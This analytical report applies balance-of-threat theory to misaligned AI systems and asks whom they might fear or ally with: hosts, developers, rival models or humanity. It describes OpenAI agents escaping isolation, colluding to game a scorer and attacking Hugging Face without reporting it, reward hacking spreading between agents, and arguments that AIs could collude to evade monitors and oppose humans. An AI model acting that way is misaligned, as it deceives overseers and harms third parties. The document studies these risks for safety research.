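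In the earlier example of a company that hosts 900 of a system's 1,000 copies, $s$ is 0.1. If obeying the host leaves the system with the equivalent of 400 copies for its own purposes, $a$ is 0.4 and the system does better to obey. If somebody could also restart 600 of the lost copies elsewhere, $s$ would be 0.7 and the system would do better to oppose the host, even though the host would be just as near and just as strong.

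The model leaves out the possibility that opposition, perhaps with allies, could prevent the host from acting. If opposition could do this, a higher $q$ would favour it, as Walt's theory would predict. The model also assumes that the system values only capability and that it knows $s$, which a system confined to one site might struggle to learn.

An alternative host would raise $s$, but the developer normally decides whether to use one. Anthropic can move work from SpaceX to Amazon or Google if either has room, but it would presumably not do this for a model it knew to be misaligned. An undetected misaligned model would benefit from the move without doing anything. Measures that protect a developer from its hosts can therefore also protect a misaligned model from them.

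They do much less to protect the model from its developer. When a developer spreads copies over four hosts, each host can stop only some of them, while the developer can still retrain or withdraw them all. For a model like Claude, whose developer and hosts are different companies, the developer is therefore the nearer threat by most of the five powers. A host is nearer only in its physical control of the machines, which matters most when it supplies a large share of them and replacements are scarce. When Google runs its own models on its own machines, both threats come from the same company.

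This ranking reverses for a copy outside the developer's control. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer can no longer retrain or delete every copy. Whoever owns the machine that runs such a copy can still retrain or delete it.

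## Do AI systems on shared infrastructure threaten one another?

When a host rents machines to several developers, their models become neighbours. If Walt's checkerboard pattern held for AI systems, those neighbours would tend to be at odds. But neighbours can reach each other easily, and two systems that can exchange messages might work together instead. Whether conflict or cooperation is more likely depends partly on what they share.

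### Which rival models share what?

| What they share | What one system might do to the other | Rival developers that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Use up chips the other could have had | OpenAI and Anthropic at CoreWeave and Microsoft; Anthropic and Google at Google and SpaceX |
| Site | Compete for space and electricity | Anthropic and SpaceX at Colossus 2 |
| Cluster | Slow the internal network or attack machines over it | Unclear |
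| Network service | Read or change files, or leave messages | Unclear |
| Chip | Slow the other's work or learn something about its data | Unlikely for large models |

Rival AI companies often rent computing power from the same host. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from CoreWeave, and SpaceX rents to Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI. Some hosts also sell access to rival models. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Google therefore serves Claude alongside its own Gemini, and Microsoft serves it alongside OpenAI's models.

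Colossus 2, in Memphis, is a clear example of rivals sharing a site. In a May 2026 filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 there and had agreed to give Anthropic capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown announced that the company would expand at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to the technology site devtake. He thanked Musk's team for finding "good homes for the Claudes", which suggests that Anthropic planned to run Claude there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), updated in August, lists the site's users as Anthropic, SpaceX and Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX has acquired.

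Other large sites have only one listed user. Epoch AI lists only Anthropic at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and only Meta at Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946.

Sharing a site may not bring two models very close. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Claude and Grok could both run at Colossus 2 and be connected no more directly than two models in different countries.

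Two large models are unlikely to share a chip, because the weights of one can fill the memory of a dozen or more chips. Agents' sandboxes need much less memory, and a hosting company can fit many customers' sandboxes on one ordinary server. Agents from rival developers may therefore come closest to each other on these servers, far from the chips that hold either model's weights.

AI systems could be even closer when they work for the same customer. If a company has agents from two developers work on the same code, each can read and change what the other writes. The host's barriers between customers don't separate these agents, because both work for the same customer.

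### How do hosts keep tenants apart?

The simplest way to separate tenants is to give each one its own servers. For smaller jobs, software called a hypervisor divides a server into virtual machines that each work like a separate computer with its own memory. The host's network blocks traffic between tenants unless they allow it, and its storage services check a user's credentials before allowing access to a file. If the files are encrypted, an intruder also needs the key to read them.

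Security researchers have found flaws in these barriers, in both processors and cloud services, that could let one tenant learn something about another's data. The best-known examples, Meltdown and Spectre, became public in 2018 and together affected most of the processors then in use. Hosts and chipmakers responded with fixes, but researchers have kept finding related flaws.

Weights are much harder to steal than passwords through a slow leak or a slow connection. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leak. Sharing a server with a rival is therefore more likely to give an AI system a way into the rival's accounts than a direct copy of the rival's weights.

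A host's barriers only separate customers from each other, so a developer that wants to keep its own agents apart has to arrange that itself.

### Would nearness lead to threat or cooperation?

A neighbour could threaten a system by spying on it, interfering with its work or taking chips it needs. SpaceX's two Colossus sites, which Epoch AI estimates had the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s in mid-2026, are an example of competition for chips. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 of those from October for $920 million a month, on top of what Anthropic already used. SpaceX can't use chips for Grok while it is renting them out. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly to keep its newer sites for its own AI work.

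But the supply of compute was also growing. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 alone to reach the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s by early 2027. If the host builds fast enough, one tenant can get more compute without leaving less for the others.

Companies, rather than their models, compete for these chips, and a model may gain nothing when its company wins. If Grok failed and SpaceX rented its chips to Anthropic, a misaligned version of Claude would benefit only if Anthropic used the chips to run that version. That version's most direct competitor for chips may be the next version of Claude, because Anthropic decides which of its models to run on the machines it rents.

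Nearness could instead help two systems cooperate, since they could easily share information, divide up work or warn each other of danger. Both possibilities fit into one formula, although Walt did not propose it. Let $c$ be the chance that two systems can reach each other, and $r$ the chance that the neighbour would use this access to do harm. If $G$ is the gain from working together and $L$ the loss from an attack, the expected value of having the neighbour is

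$$V = c\,[(1-r)G - rL].$$

The neighbour is a net danger if the chance of harm, $r$, is greater than $G/(G+L)$. For example, if the loss from an attack, $L$, is three times the gain from cooperation, $G$, the neighbour is a net danger when $r$ is above 25 percent. Moving the systems closer together raises $c$, which increases both the benefit of a good neighbour and the danger of a bad one, but can't change which kind a neighbour is.

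Nearness can change the sign only if it also affects $r$, for example by giving the systems something scarce to fight over. A shared border usually gives states something to fight over, but two agents that share a message service and don't compete for anything have little reason to fight, even though they can easily reach each other.

### What did OpenAI's agents do when they found each other?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models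 and datasets.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report but did not pay them for the investigation.

The agents communicated through a shared service that supplied software to their sandboxes. Wijk and colleagues understand that the service's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep different users' activity apart. The agents were neighbours because they shared this network service, whether or not they also shared a chip or a building.

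Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in about 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified flaw can't be used to break in, which they had not intended. One agent with an impossible task used the service to ask for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of them. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. The agents also developed rules for using shared resources, such as naming an owner or asking for objections before making a change.

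The agents worked together because they all had the same goal of making the automated scorer pass tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. One agent's success took nothing away from the others, and a general trick would help all of them. They even shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and other agents pressed them to do it. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero. That reasoning makes its sacrifice weaker evidence of altruism than it seems.

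The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for a general trick, as the agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board took part. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons, sometimes several per agent, given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers.

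The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had found early on how to produce answers the scorer accepted, but they wrongly expected it to check their method. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did so.

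The agents had a common goal, but they sometimes got in each other's way and needed some protection from each other. They ignored requests to wait, and one found its work changed after asking others not to touch it. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and triggered an action. After this, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

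The incident is good evidence that a shared channel can quickly turn isolated agents into an organised group, but much weaker evidence about rivals, because all the agents came from one developer and had the same kind of task. About 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, so cooperation didn't require identical weights. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. They joined forces to get better scores rather than to resist a common threat, so this was not balancing in Walt's sense.

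The evidence is also stronger for what the agents did than for why they did it. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or been too charitable in describing their reasoning.

### Does cheating spread between neighbours?

An AI system can also influence its neighbours without proposing that they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents copy each other's cheating. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each programming problem in the main experiments came with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and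 Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. In some networks, the planted honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When they gave warnings, it reached only 12 percent, so neighbours could also discourage cheating.

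Vaid assigned each agent's neighbours. In some networks, the agents had fixed positions on a grid and saw the work of those around them. In others, Vaid reshuffled the links at random. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in the random networks and 26 percent in the grids, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. Because the agents couldn't choose their neighbours, the gap between 44 and 2 percent can't be due to cheaters seeking each other out.

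The gap is still only a rough measure of how much a cheating neighbour matters. Only the planted cheater was certain to cheat, and whether an agent's other neighbours cheated depended on what they had seen and how tempting their problem was. On a second problem, nobody cheated. Judging by the numbers of agents, four of the 12 networks used this problem. If the comparison includes those networks, they lower the cheating rate among agents without cheating neighbours, so part of the gap reflects the difference between the problems.

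Some agents also cheated before any of their neighbours had. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the agents Vaid had not planted, so its influence probably can't explain most of the 11 percent that cheated in the first round. One likely cause is that the agents could see honest code failing. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with 2 of the 314 agents that saw an empty record.

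Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because they controlled what each agent saw. When the record of teammates' work contained one cheat that the system had accepted, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated.

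Vaid suggests that agents learn from an accepted cheat both what the system permits and how to cheat. The large networks had no labels that marked a cheat as accepted, so seeing a method that worked may have mattered more there. The cheating agent gained nothing from being copied, so cheating can spread between neighbours that have no alliance.

This kind of influence could threaten a misaligned AI system that wanted to keep its goals, although Vaid didn't study such systems. Vaid's results suggest that the influence may be temporary. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

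In Vaid's large networks, every agent that wasn't planted ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and the smaller experiments tested other models separately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So one developer's model may resist an influence that easily changes another developer's model. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so the result may depend on the task.

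### How could researchers test rival systems?

Neither OpenAI's incident nor Vaid's networks involved conflict between systems with opposed goals. An experiment on rival systems would need to use AI models from at least two developers and vary proximity and goals separately.

Researchers could give pairs of agents tasks that require computing power. In the near condition, the two agents would share a file store and a message service. In the far condition, they could reach each other only through a slow channel with several access boundaries. The agents would either have their own chips, which would make their goals compatible, or draw on a fixed pool, where one could succeed only at the other's expense. The researchers would assign pairs to these conditions at random and record how often the agents helped, spied on or sabotaged each other.

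The table gives the expected effect of moving two agents closer together.

| Hypothesis | Compatible goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness creates threat | More sabotage | More sabotage |
| Nearness amplifies the effect of goals | More help | More sabotage |
| Nearness creates cooperation | More help | More help |

OpenAI's incident is consistent with either of the last two rows because the agents' goals were compatible. The condition with opposed goals would distinguish the two rows.

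The experiment would also need pairs of agents from the same developer, to show whether rivals treat each other differently. In some runs, researchers could hide which developer made each agent. With 84 pairs in each condition (Vaid often used 84 agents), they would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the sabotage rate from 40 to 62 percent. Detecting a smaller effect would require more pairs.

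Researchers could test alliances more directly by adding a third agent that was far from the other two but had as many chips as either. If the agents behaved as Walt says states do, one that had to choose an ally would, other things equal, more often side with the distant agent against its neighbour.

The hardest part would be giving the agents goals they really held. An AI model that competes for chips because it was instructed to might readily agree to share them, but a misaligned system that wanted the chips for its own purposes might not.

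## How near is humanity at large to an AI system?

A misaligned AI system might also have reason to fear everyone outside the companies that run it. Humanity at large is powerful but has little direct access to the machines, so it resembles a distant power, like an offshore state. But more than a billion people use AI, and every data centre stands on some state's land, so humans and AI systems also resemble two populations in the same territory. Both comparisons apply theories about people to a case that the theorists mostly did not consider.

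### Humanity as a distant power

People who want to stop a model but have no access to it need help from someone who has it. They can press a government for a law, go to court, or persuade a power company not to supply a site. None of this affects the model until somebody restricts the machines or orders the host or developer to act.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals by requiring a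 licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

The threshold for "significant" is lower than it sounds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure for comparing chips. That is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the chips at Colossus 1. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

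The rule regulates the owner of a server in Malaysia, who needs American permission to get the chips, and does not try to block the signal between that server and a company in Shanghai. It also counts several data centres as one if a network links them so that they work as a unit, so for this purpose the US government measures distance by connection and not by miles. The same rule removed an export classification for model weights from a January 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced. American officials are therefore trying much harder to control where chips go than where weights go.

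The US government was slow to use this power. It began restricting advanced chips in October 2022 but took four years to cover rented ones. Much of the delay came from disagreement about policy, since a government that had decided to act could send police to a data centre on its own land the same day. The distance between a government and a model therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for officials to agree.

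### Voting on where the machines stand

On 3 November 2026, two weeks before the chip rule took effect, voters in ten American states voted directly on 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

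Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt limit rules out anything like Colossus 1. Among the weaker measures, one in Wisconsin requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million, and some in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

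These votes show that ordinary people can affect AI without access to a model. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. But a town's ban applies only within the town, so a company can build elsewhere, and bans on new construction leave existing data centres running. The effect would be larger if states followed. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) reports that many winning candidates had promised to clamp down on data centres.

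Mahoney traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight. Those residents live physically closer to Claude and Grok than nearly anyone else. Their proximity gave them much to object to but little power over the systems, and both companies have kept expanding there.

Their quarrel was with a company over air quality and electricity bills, and the chip rule is part of a contest between the United States and China. These cases are evidence only about the routes people could use to balance against a misaligned AI system if they wanted to, since neither is an example of people doing so.

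### Distance in the other direction

The distance from an AI model to people is much shorter than the distance from people to the model. Describing humanity as a distant power takes only the second distance into account. A user may give an AI agent access to email, files and a bank account. The agent can delete the files in a second, but the user can only end the conversation or revoke the access, and cannot change the weights.

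Both pictures can be right. The long distance from most people to a misaligned AI system's weights affects how much they threaten it, while the short distance from AI agents to people's computers affects how much AI threatens people. The two threats are connected because people who feel threatened may press their governments to act, which would make humanity more dangerous to the system.

### Goldstein on war without borders

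In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, imagines AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly as much power as humans. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein argues that the two sides might still fight, because they could disagree about who would win or be unable to trust each other to keep a deal as AI grew stronger. He discusses territory when he asks whether such a war would stay limited.

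He describes limited war as a problem of coordination. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let $r$ be the chance, in one side's judgement, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

$$0.4r > 0.3r + 0.1(1-r),$$

which is true when $r$ is more than one half. With these payoffs, two sides that both prefer a limited war will still fight a total one if each thinks the other will probably do so.

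Enemies may be unable to negotiate limits during a war, but Schelling showed that people can often coordinate without talking. If several players must name the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to choose 1, because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. A shoreline can serve as one in war, because it is an obvious place to stop and an army that crosses it has clearly broken the limit. A line halfway across a plain is much less stable, since a small advance beyond it looks little different from the advance that led up to it.

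Schelling also thought it mattered whether a limit applied to both sides, so that each could answer a violation in kind. A government may spare enemy cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or land that humans could spare in return. Human cities may also contain the data centres, so people could not attack the machines without killing one another. Goldstein adds that Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient tends to keep the peace between powers on distant continents, and he sees no obvious equivalent between humans and AI.

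Access boundaries are a partial equivalent of geographic ones, but they make poor focal points because a login stops only those without the password, so the two sides do not face the same limit. The best candidate may be the boundary around a network with no outside connection. Like a shoreline, it is either crossed or not, but people might not be able to tell whether a copy of the system was already on the other side.

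Goldstein may also underrate how conspicuous AI's physical infrastructure is. The largest data centres are enormous and few, and research groups publish their locations. He does mention one way to use this, borrowed from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which humans would publish a price list matching each human city to a computing cluster. This would deter only a system that depended on those clusters, and a system with plenty of copies elsewhere might not.

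### Should AI systems have a territory?

Goldstein suggests that humans could create the missing border by giving AI systems a state of their own, for example in Antarctica. A war might then be over where the border ran, and each side could see when the other had crossed it.

A border in the ice would confine software less effectively than soldiers. If copies of the AI systems kept running in Ohio and Malaysia, the territory would add a base without separating the two sides, unless humans could check that the systems outside it did not belong to the new state. The state would also own its machines, so its AI systems would no longer depend on human hosts who could switch them off. In Boulding's terms, humans would give a possible enemy home strength in return for a clearer front line, which is a poor trade unless war is already likely.

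The suggestion also conflicts with other parts of the paper. Goldstein proposes making it harder for AI systems to act together, for example by building them in very different ways or giving them strong attachments to particular human states. He also discusses how to prevent an AI revolution in a weak state. A common territory would help AI systems organise. He treats his proposals as a list of options rather than a plan, and another option, having existing democracies admit AI systems as citizens, is almost the opposite of separation.

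### Why mixed groups can come to fear each other

Humans and AI systems could fight a war even if the AI systems had no state. Goldstein points out that most recent wars have been civil wars, and that humans and AI systems with few rights inside human countries might relate to each other as "two ethnic groups occupying the same country." He uses the comparison to discuss exclusion, fear and status. Extending it to research on where groups live goes beyond his paper.

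*The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (Posen, 1993) is the best-known account of why neighbouring groups turn on each other. In a security dilemma, one side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other, which responds in ways that leave the first side less safe. Posen argued that when an empire collapses and each group must suddenly protect itself, any armed and united neighbour looks dangerous, because the qualities that help a group defend itself also help it attack.

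Mixed settlement makes this worse. Some members of a group may live in small "islands" surrounded by another group, where they are easy to besiege and hard to defend. Their relatives elsewhere may decide that only a quick attack can save them, especially if the surrounding group is weak now but growing stronger. Small armed bands can also do great damage when their targets live in the next village. But Posen notes that islands can be large enough to defend themselves, and that a group that holds some of the other side's people may use them as hostages to deter an attack.

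Parts of this fit AI well. A system that copied itself to another company's servers to survive deletion would look like one preparing an attack, and would need the same skills. Human precautions are similarly ambiguous, because a company that installs an emergency brake may intend to use it once in a crisis or every week. Each data centre also resembles an island, since the humans around it control its power and network.

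The parallel is weaker for rescue. Unlike a besieged village, an AI system can be copied, and one surviving copy may be enough to preserve it, so it would have less reason than Posen's groups to fight for any particular island.

The largest difference is that Posen wrote about places where central authority had collapsed. Human governments still control the land under every data centre, and people can call the police, whereas a misaligned AI system can't because the police would help to switch it off. Only the system would be in something like Posen's anarchy. This could make it fearful without making people feel the same urgency, so a spiral of fear on both sides is less likely than it was in Yugoslavia, one of Posen's two main cases.

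### Does separation bring peace?

If mixing causes fear, separating the groups might end it. Kaufmann argued in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) that an ethnic civil war can end in a stable peace only when the two sides live apart in enclaves they can defend. He thought war hardens identities, so people cannot rely on a power-sharing government to keep them safe from neighbours who recently tried to kill them. In *When All Else Fails* (1998), he recommended separation only in the most extreme cases, as the lesser evil.

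Political scientists have mainly tested whether partition, the division of a country's territory, prevents further war. A 2007 study by Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder found that it did when it created a new, internationally recognised state. Chapman and Roeder counted a broad range of renewed violence as failure. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reanalysed the data in *What's in a Line?* (2009) and counted only a return to civil war, the estimated benefit fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. They also argued that only 39 of the 72 wars in the sample were really about national self-determination, the subject of Chapman and Roeder's theory. The benefit was again not significant when they analysed only those 39.

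The sample contained seven such partitions, of which one, Palestine, had failed. A second failure would have doubled the failure rate from 14 to 29 percent. With so few cases, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that partition does nothing. Governments may also divide a country only when hatred is unusually severe, which would make partition look less effective than it is. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl rightly call their evidence suggestive, but they conclude that partition does not work in general.

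The evidence from individual partitions is mixed. Eritrea separated from Ethiopia in 1993, and the two fought a bloody war from 1998 to 2000. Cyprus has had no war since its Greek and Turkish populations were forced apart in 1974, but Turkey's superior army helped keep the peace. Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought since 1971, but India lies between them. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, is more favourable to partition but argues that the result depends on statehood, where people live and the balance of power after the war.

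It is also uncertain whether mixing was the problem. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that very diverse societies are no more prone to armed conflict than others, but that rebellions were more likely where the state excluded a large part of the population from power because of its ethnicity. If the comparison with ethnic groups holds, this supports Goldstein's proposal to include AI systems in existing states more than his proposal to give them their own. The comparison may fail, because a minority shut out of government usually wants things that its neighbours can understand and live with. A misaligned AI system might have goals incompatible with human survival, and political rights would then make it more dangerous.

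Extending Kaufmann's solution to AI has a more basic problem. His enclaves keep the peace because each group can defend its own. An enclave that AI systems could defend would be a data centre that humans could not shut down, so people would lose one of their main protections. Humans could instead confine a system to an isolated network, which would protect people but leave the system with more to fear.

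### Is humanity one actor?

Writers on AI risk often treat humanity as a single party. For example, Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that an advanced AI might come to see "us" as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate us. Treating humanity as one party is reasonable for describing what is at stake, since everyone could lose, but it is less useful for measuring distance, because people differ greatly in how easily they can reach the machines.

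| Group | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the developer or host | Stop or delete copies directly | Company rules and their own permissions |
| Government where the machines stand | Order a shutdown or seize the machines | Courts, and knowing which machines to seize |
| Government that controls the supply of chips | Restrict future computing power | Slow rules and smuggling |
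| Power company | Cut off a whole site | Contracts and harm to other customers |
| Local voters | Block new data centres | The town boundary |
| Users | Withdraw access and stop paying | No control of the weights |

Averaging over these groups would be misleading. If a hundred engineers can delete a model and eight billion people cannot, the average person is very far away, but that does not make the model any safer. The shortest distance matters more, and the companies with direct access are the closest. If humanity's distance were simply that of its nearest members, there would be no reason to consider humanity separately from the developer and the host.

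Humanity at large is treated separately from the companies that host AI systems because other people can determine what those companies do. A government that can give a host a binding order doesn't need its own access to the data centre. The host then works like a forward base, letting the state apply almost its full strength, provided that the host obeys and the government knows which model to stop. A host with a determined government behind it is therefore a greater threat to the system than the same host alone.

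How much of humanity's strength could arrive this way depends on whether people agree, and they are often more worried about each other than about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of falling behind could drive the United States and China into a race in which both neglect safety. The chip rule was part of that rivalry. A government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it may hesitate to shut down its own best model, even if it has doubts about the model's goals.

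A serious attack by an AI system might quickly unite governments against it. Posen's argument implies that a more united humanity would look more threatening to the system, even if nobody gained new access to it. Even united governments would be nearer to some copies of the system than to others. American officials could get a court order against a data centre in Memphis, but for one in Malaysia they would need the Malaysian government's help or would have to wait until the data centre's owner wanted more chips.

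## Whom would nearness lead AI systems to ally against?

In balance-of-threat theory, whether a misaligned AI system would ally against its host, a rival system or humanity at large depends on the proximity, power, offensive capability and perceived intentions of each. Walt gives no formula for combining these factors. The formula below is only an illustration, but it shows how much the ranking of threats depends on proximity.

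### An illustrative ranking

Suppose each actor gets an invented score between 0 and 1 on each component, and its threat is the product of the four scores. Multiplying makes some sense, because an actor with no power, or no way to reach the system, then poses no threat however hostile it is. The host in this example also develops the model, as Google does with Gemini, so one company can stop, retrain and delete the model.

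| | Power | Proximity | Offensive capability | Hostile intent | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Co-located rival | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| Humanity at large | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The host ranks first even though it has less than a third of humanity's power. If networks had abolished distance, every proximity would be 1. The host would stay at 0.135 and the rival would rise to 0.03, but humanity would lead with 0.20. With these scores, humanity overtakes the host once humanity's proximity passes 0.675, which might happen if a government could reliably order the host to act.

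The rival's low score also depends on circumstances. If the rival could reach all of the system's files and had both the skill and the desire to alter them, it would score 1.0 for proximity and 0.9 each for capability and intent. Its threat score would rise ninefold to 0.162, exceeding the host's, even though its power had not changed.

A system's choice of allies would depend on which party it feared most. If it feared its host most, it would seek help from rival systems or from people outside the company. If it feared humanity most, it would seek help from other AI systems. If it feared the rival most, it would side with the host, which can switch the rival off. An engineer who moved the rival to a separate file store could therefore unknowingly change whom the system had reason to ally against.

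Multiplying the scores also gives every component the same weight, which Walt never says they have. Let $w$ be the weight of proximity, so that

$$\text{threat} = \text{power} \times \text{proximity}^{\,w} \times \text{capability} \times \text{intent}.$$

The table uses $w = 1$; with $w = 0$, proximity would have no effect. The host's score doesn't change with $w$, because its proximity is 1, while humanity's is $0.20 \times 0.2^w$. Humanity therefore ranks first if $w$ is below about 0.24. Nobody has estimated $w$ for AI systems, so the theory alone doesn't determine whether the host or humanity ranks first.

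### Nearness as a channel for bargaining

In this ranking, nearness matters only because it makes an actor more dangerous, but it could also matter because it lets two parties negotiate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would join forces against people because they could bargain with each other much faster and more fully than with us. Ruthenis writes about communication and doesn't mention Walt or proximity, so the connection is this report's own.

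The essay replies to people who hope to control very capable AI systems by setting them against each other. For example, one system might supervise another. Since neither is loyal to the other, each should be willing to report the other's plots to its human overseers.

Ruthenis first lists existing objections to this plan. Very good reasoners might come to reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choices, and so keep to a deal they had never discussed. Or they might learn to read each other's goals from their code. They could then build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals, and hand it everything they owned. People could not join such a deal, because we don't know how to write down our own values or check whether a system shares them. The systems might also hide messages to each other in ordinary text.

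Ruthenis finds these objections plausible but unnecessary, since powerful enemies often combine against weaker parties without such methods. In the essay's main example, two hostile industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At one of these meetings, the nation that received the offer hints at it to score a point. The other nation grows suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and once it knows of the scheme it can make a better offer. The tribe loses because it is absent when the terms change, and the two nations divide the territory between them without becoming loyal to each other.

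Suppose each exchange of offers between two AI systems has an independent 1 percent chance of producing a deal that both prefer to anything people have offered them. If they complete 100 exchanges while they wait for people to reply, their chance of reaching a deal rises from 1 percent to about 63 percent. But faster talks won't create such a deal if none exists, and even a good deal is useless if neither side expects the other to keep it. The argument about reading code therefore matters more than Ruthenis suggests, because enemies that find terms quickly still need a reason to trust each other.

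If two systems could trust each other, nearness would not only amplify their existing relationship but also make them less likely to attack each other, because closer contact would let them settle more of their disputes.

The alliance Ruthenis predicts is also not quite balancing, because the AI systems combine for gain, as in Schweller's account of states that join the stronger side for profit. In the essay, people are the weaker side and hold resources that the systems want, so the systems would have reason to combine even if people posed no danger to them. If people credibly promised never to delete a system, balance-of-threat theory predicts that the coalition against them would weaken, but Ruthenis's argument implies that it would hold as long as people had something worth taking.

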